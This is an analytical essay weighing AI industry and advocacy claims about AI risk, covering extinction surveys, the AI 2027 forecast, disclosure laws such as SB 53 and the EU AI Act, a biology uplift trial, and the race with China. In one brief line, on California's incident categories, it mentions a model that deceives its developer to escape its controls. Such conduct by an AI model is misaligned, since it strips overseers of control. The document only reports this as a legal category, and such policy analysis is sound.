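Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group concerned with automated decisions, thinks AI companies warn of existential risk to distract politicians. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts them with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control the technology.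 He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then ignored it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction, and months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

The order of events fits his theory, but ChatGPT's release shortly before could also explain the change. The final AI Act also added duties, absent from the Commission's 2021 draft, for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If the warnings were meant to spare those companies from regulation, they partly backfired.

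Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) reposted a passage from a BBC feature of the same year, in which critics argued that AI companies have a financial motive for spreading fear, because it exaggerates the technology's potential and raises share prices. Technology leaders replied that they were only warning people about an inevitable future, and that safety was a top priority.

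*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks thought Anthropic was frightening people to get regulation, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks companies frighten people to avoid it. Both could be right about different companies or laws, but the same law can't be evidence for both claims.

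#### An early example

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. Critics said the company was seeking attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

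People often cite OpenAI's February 2019 decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 as a false alarm. The model was harmless by today's standards, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time, and OpenAI reversed its decision as evidence came in. The delay also cost OpenAI little, since it wasn't selling GPT-2. No government institute could test the model and say whether the fear was reasonable, as AISI did with Mythos seven years later.

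#### What the warnings cost

Anthropic's warning about Mythos counts as a signal in the economists' sense because it cost the company money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. But the $100 million was in credits for its own product, which cost Anthropic less to provide than their face value. The partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would pay for any use beyond their credits. Because Anthropic sells to businesses, the limited release was also a good way to introduce the model to major customers.

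By October Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access, so it had delayed and restricted sales rather than abandoned them.

OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach and later shelved a planned release. These decisions are harder to explain as marketing, because a company in a close race falls behind when it stops, and few customers are impressed to hear that a product isn't safe to sell. Fear of another breach, and of the lawsuits and investigations that might follow, would explain them better, but that fear would make sense only if OpenAI believed its own warning.

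Companies usually give up much less by making statements about extinction. An executive can sign one and keep working on the next model the same day, as Kayser-Bril complains.

#### Which laws they supported

Anthropic has supported some laws that apply to it. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it doesn't protect Anthropic from start-ups in the way Stigler's theory would predict. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports similar rules. Anthropic said "vast resources" had gone to groups that oppose them.

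Sacks could reply that complying with SB 53 is easier for Anthropic than for its large rivals, because Anthropic already published most of what the law requires. That may be true for rivals that publish less. But if the public needed the information anyway, the law isn't regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The same law lends some support to Kayser-Bril's theory, because it covers catastrophes but not discrimination or deepfakes. A company that wanted to draw attention away from present harms would be happy to endorse it. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to check whether companies that support rules on catastrophes also fight rules on present harms harder than other technology firms do.

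OpenAI's record is more mixed. It opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and its president has funded a campaign against strict state laws. Yet it asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026. A national law could replace stricter state ones, so the request alone doesn't show that OpenAI wants tough regulation.

#### Who else saw the danger

Outside evidence shows that developers did not invent the danger of AI cyberattacks. AISI, which doesn't sell AI models, confirmed that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network, and Hugging Face suffered a real attack. The claim that developers exaggerate the danger has more support. Maintainers rated many of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger as less severe than Claude did, and Stenberg found that most of the supposed vulnerabilities in curl were harmless.

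A company can also promote itself with a true warning. In April, Anthropic warned of a real problem and described its product as better than nearly all human experts. Outsiders have no comparable way to confirm the industry's warnings about extinction, so whether people believe them depends much more on how far they trust the speaker.

### What developers have to publish

Most of the checks described above relied on something the developer chose to provide, such as early access to a model or a public ledger. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models and how they build and use them. In its December 2025 edition, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions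 and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't prove that individual companies became more secretive. The index doesn't assess whether the disclosures are true.

Governments have started to require some disclosure, but much of it goes only to officials:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
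| The public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework | A summary of the training data |
| Officials get | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports | Incident reports, and technical documents on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

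California's law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that part. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

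The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban is close to the law against lying that Grossman thought might be enough to make sellers disclose everything. However, it wouldn't cover OpenAI's table of ARC-AGI-3 scores, because a flattering comparison on puzzle games isn't a statement about catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach may not count as a reportable incident in California either. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the breach did count, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering it to file a report, which would have gone to the state's emergency services office rather than to the public.

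The EU goes further on testing by requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to use independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore never see much of what officials learn about a model.

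## Advocacy groups' claims checked against outside evidence

Advocacy groups seldom have a product that outsiders can test, so checking their claims means tracing a figure to its source, waiting until a forecast's date has passed, or running an experiment.

### The 5% chance of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), more than 350 AI experts and public figures signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

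The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people with very different views could sign it, and it is hard to disprove. Campaigners get their numbers from other sources. The best known, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from surveys of AI researchers.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest of these surveys, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed 18,459 working addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% replied. Each researcher got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a broader question on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

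| What researchers gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

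The first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But the researchers asked about control gave a median twice as high, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

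The median and the mean also differ. At least half of the researchers who got the first question answered 5% or less, but a minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean up to 16.2%. A campaigner can therefore accurately quote 5%, 16% or 19% from the same survey.

Researchers who worry about AI might have been more likely to answer the survey. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no sign of a large bias when they checked. They also warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

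The survey took place a few months after the statement, so the campaign could have influenced the answers. It probably had little effect, because when 149 researchers answered the first question in 2022, their median was also 5%, with a mean of 15.7%.

#### How the figure changes as people repeat it

The 5% figure is older than the statement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes it from a previous survey, as the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* attributes the 2022 version to 738 experts, but Grace and colleagues say that only 559 answered that question. Field writes that roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophe more than a 10% chance. For the broad question, the correct figure is 38% who gave at least a 10% chance. The difference between "more than" and "at least" matters because many people choose round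 numbers like 10%. Grace and colleagues also mix up "at least" and "greater than" in their own text.

Kestin and Soares repeat the survey result properly in only a few lines, giving the question's full wording, the median, the mean and the number of answers. In casual use, people tend to shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction", which makes the researchers sound more certain that everyone would die.

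Other results in the survey suit campaigners less well. About 55% of those asked thought concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The researchers were also split on how fast AI should progress. About 35% said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% said faster progress and 27% the current speed. The Future of Life Institute's open letter that March had called for a six-month pause, which is a different proposal, but the answers are poor evidence that the field wanted to slow down. There was much more agreement about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

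#### Would 5% be enough to act on?

Other estimates vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for AI was about 10%. Field cites one computer scientist who says 99% and another, Yann LeCun, who says effectively zero.

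Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the exact probability of an AI disaster matters less than people think, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. A 5% risk would be 500,000 times higher. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". He thinks that people who want to set the risk aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

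One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, but those estimates double when a survey changes a few words. His principle is a good reason to investigate the risk even if the true figure is well below 5%. It doesn't show that a moratorium would be better than compulsory audits. That also depends on how well each would work and what it would cost.

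### A forecast that marked itself

Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors' own review from early 2026, concluded that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
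| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading developer worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecasters averaged their scores by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging all 15 individually would have given them a higher score, 75%. They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared. Progress on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete was 66% as fast as the faulty graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a central version of their model.

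Even so, the authors were grading their own predictions, and some of the grades required generous judgement. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors now think the lead is between zero and two months, and one reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was ahead. AI had also sped up AI research much less than the scenario predicted. The authors said their starting estimate was too high because METR hadn't yet published a randomised trial in which developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. They made a similar defence in the comments at Second Thoughts, a blog that discussed their record.

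An outside check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, also found that AI agents were behind the scenario's timeline. But many other forecasters made the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says forecasters overshot. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected a best score of 88% on the coding test by the end of the year, but the actual best was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

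At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening in 2027. The scenario's authors expected it somewhat later because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 70–90% in one update and nearer 75% in July 2026.

People also disagree about what the scenario was supposed to predict. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Adding detail makes any story less likely, since even ten independent events with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he started writing, but by early 2026 he expected full automation of coding in 2029, and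 Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. When a question in the House of Lords cited the scenario in January 2026, its authors had been moving their forecasts back for a year.

### Could AI help someone make a virus?

*AI 2027* imagined that a model in late 2025 could offer "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". Its authors marked this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels for biology. Those levels are the companies' own judgements about how much caution a model needs, so the check relied on two sources that, like the authors, have a stake in the matter.

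A laboratory experiment provides better evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The others could use only the rest of the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in and working without a protocol or a teacher.

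Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The difference between the groups comes down to one person, so the result doesn't show that AI is useless here. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The best evidence of a benefit was in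 growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

The trial by Hong and colleagues counts against claims that mid-2025 chatbots could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models, which may make fewer of the errors that held people back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences. People may also have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues cite both reasons for not treating their result as a worst case. The trial didn't test trained scientists, who could spot a bad answer, and it didn't require anyone to obtain materials, a step that would make a real attack harder. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

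The funders included Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, and the developers' Frontier Model Forum. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the study's design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and judged the samples without knowing who had used AI, which makes it hard for a funder's wishes to affect the result.

### Is it mostly hype?

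Some critics who focus on immediate harms claim the opposite, that the abilities of frontier AI are mostly hype. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue a version of this in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Leach took a similar view in a study of Senate hearings.

Research-level mathematics is a hard test of that claim. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the most difficult part of Epoch AI's benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which works out to 42 of 43 problems.

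Epoch had corrected the benchmark in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 had shrunk from 50 problems to 43. These changes can't explain the rise. Even if the errors had made 42% of the original 50 problems impossible to answer correctly, the best model in 2025 would have solved only two or three of the remaining 29, or about 9%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, so a sceptic may prefer other tests, but those show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to challenge AI for years were becoming too easy within months.

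Test scores in July 2025 supported the claim that AI couldn't do this kind of mathematics, but 14 months later the claim was wrong. A milder version of the hype claim, that high test scores exaggerate how useful a model is, has held up better. The models in the biology trial had beaten experts on written biology tests, and developers in METR's trial worked more slowly with AI. But both trials used models from 2025, so the milder claim also needs newer evidence.

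### Would rules let China win?

Groups that oppose regulation often say that strict rules would hand the lead in AI to China. The claim assumes that the race is close, and Stanford HAI's figures support that. They come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one:

| Developer | Arena rating, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 |
| xAI | 1,495 |
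| Google | 1,494 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 |
| Alibaba (China) | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1,424 |

The ratings work like those in chess. If one model is rated d points above another, voters should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). With a 54-point lead, Anthropic's model would beat Alibaba's only about 58% of the time.

That doesn't show that rules would change who is ahead. Chinese companies got this close when the United States had hardly any rules for frontier models. California's disclosure law, SB 53, had been in effect for only three months by March 2026. To support the claim, its backers would have to show that a particular rule delays releases by longer than the lead.

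The ratings measure only which answers people like, so a Chinese model could match an American one in conversation but be further behind at hacking or research. They also predate GPT-6 Astra and several other major launches.

### What campaigners have found out themselves

Advocacy groups and former employees have sometimes told the public things that developers hadn't. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares. Vox published leaked exit documents that May, and OpenAI released former employees from the restriction. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Some groups, including the AI Whistleblower Initiative, now specialise in supporting whistleblowers.

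Other groups collect and compare existing information from scattered sources. In 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two critics of the industry, assembled *The OpenAI Files*, an archive about the company's leadership and restructuring plans. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

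The index shows which companies publish their whistleblowing policies, which would be hard to learn from separate system cards. The letter grades are less objective because the institute, which campaigns about existential risk, decides what the index covers. A group concerned with discrimination could produce an equally careful scorecard that ranks a different company first. Leaks are also selective, since insiders choose which documents to pass on, but a genuine document is still evidence whatever the leaker's motives.

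### Money, ties and mistakes

Risk-focused groups are less separate from developers than their criticism suggests. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A donor with such an investment could lose money if the group's campaign succeeded, but might gain if new rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

The researchers' survey also has ties to campaigners. Grace and colleagues thank Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, for help with the research. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and published the questions, so readers can check for slanted wording. But someone who hears the statement, the pause letter and the 5% figure may think all three come from unconnected sources.

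Campaigners face few penalties for getting things wrong. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to developers, so an advocacy group that exaggerates the danger, or a super PAC that exaggerates the cost of preventing it, mainly risks embarrassment. *AI 2027* voluntarily published its errors, which deserves credit, but a group whose donors like its message has little reason to do the same.

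### Choosing the message that works

Safety campaigners disagree about whether to lead with the danger that worries them most or the one that gets people to act. In Seismic's message test, jobs and children did better than extinction. Social Change Lab, a British research group, got a similar result for extinction in a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and extinction scored 14, the lowest score. Jobs scored only 58, so the two tests differ on which messages work.

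The practical case for following such results is that campaigners face well-funded opponents and have no duty to open with their least persuasive argument. A parent who supports outside audits because of what a chatbot told a teenager isn't being tricked if the audits would protect teenagers.

In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares urged people who fear extinction to say so plainly instead of citing more respectable worries. ControlAI's experience gives his advice some support, since it has talked openly about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures. Politicians may respond differently from the public, though, and signing a statement requires little of them.

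If every advocacy group leads with the messages that score best in tests, people will hear most about the harms that make them angry, whether or not those are the most likely or the most serious. They may then support a law that deals only with those harms.
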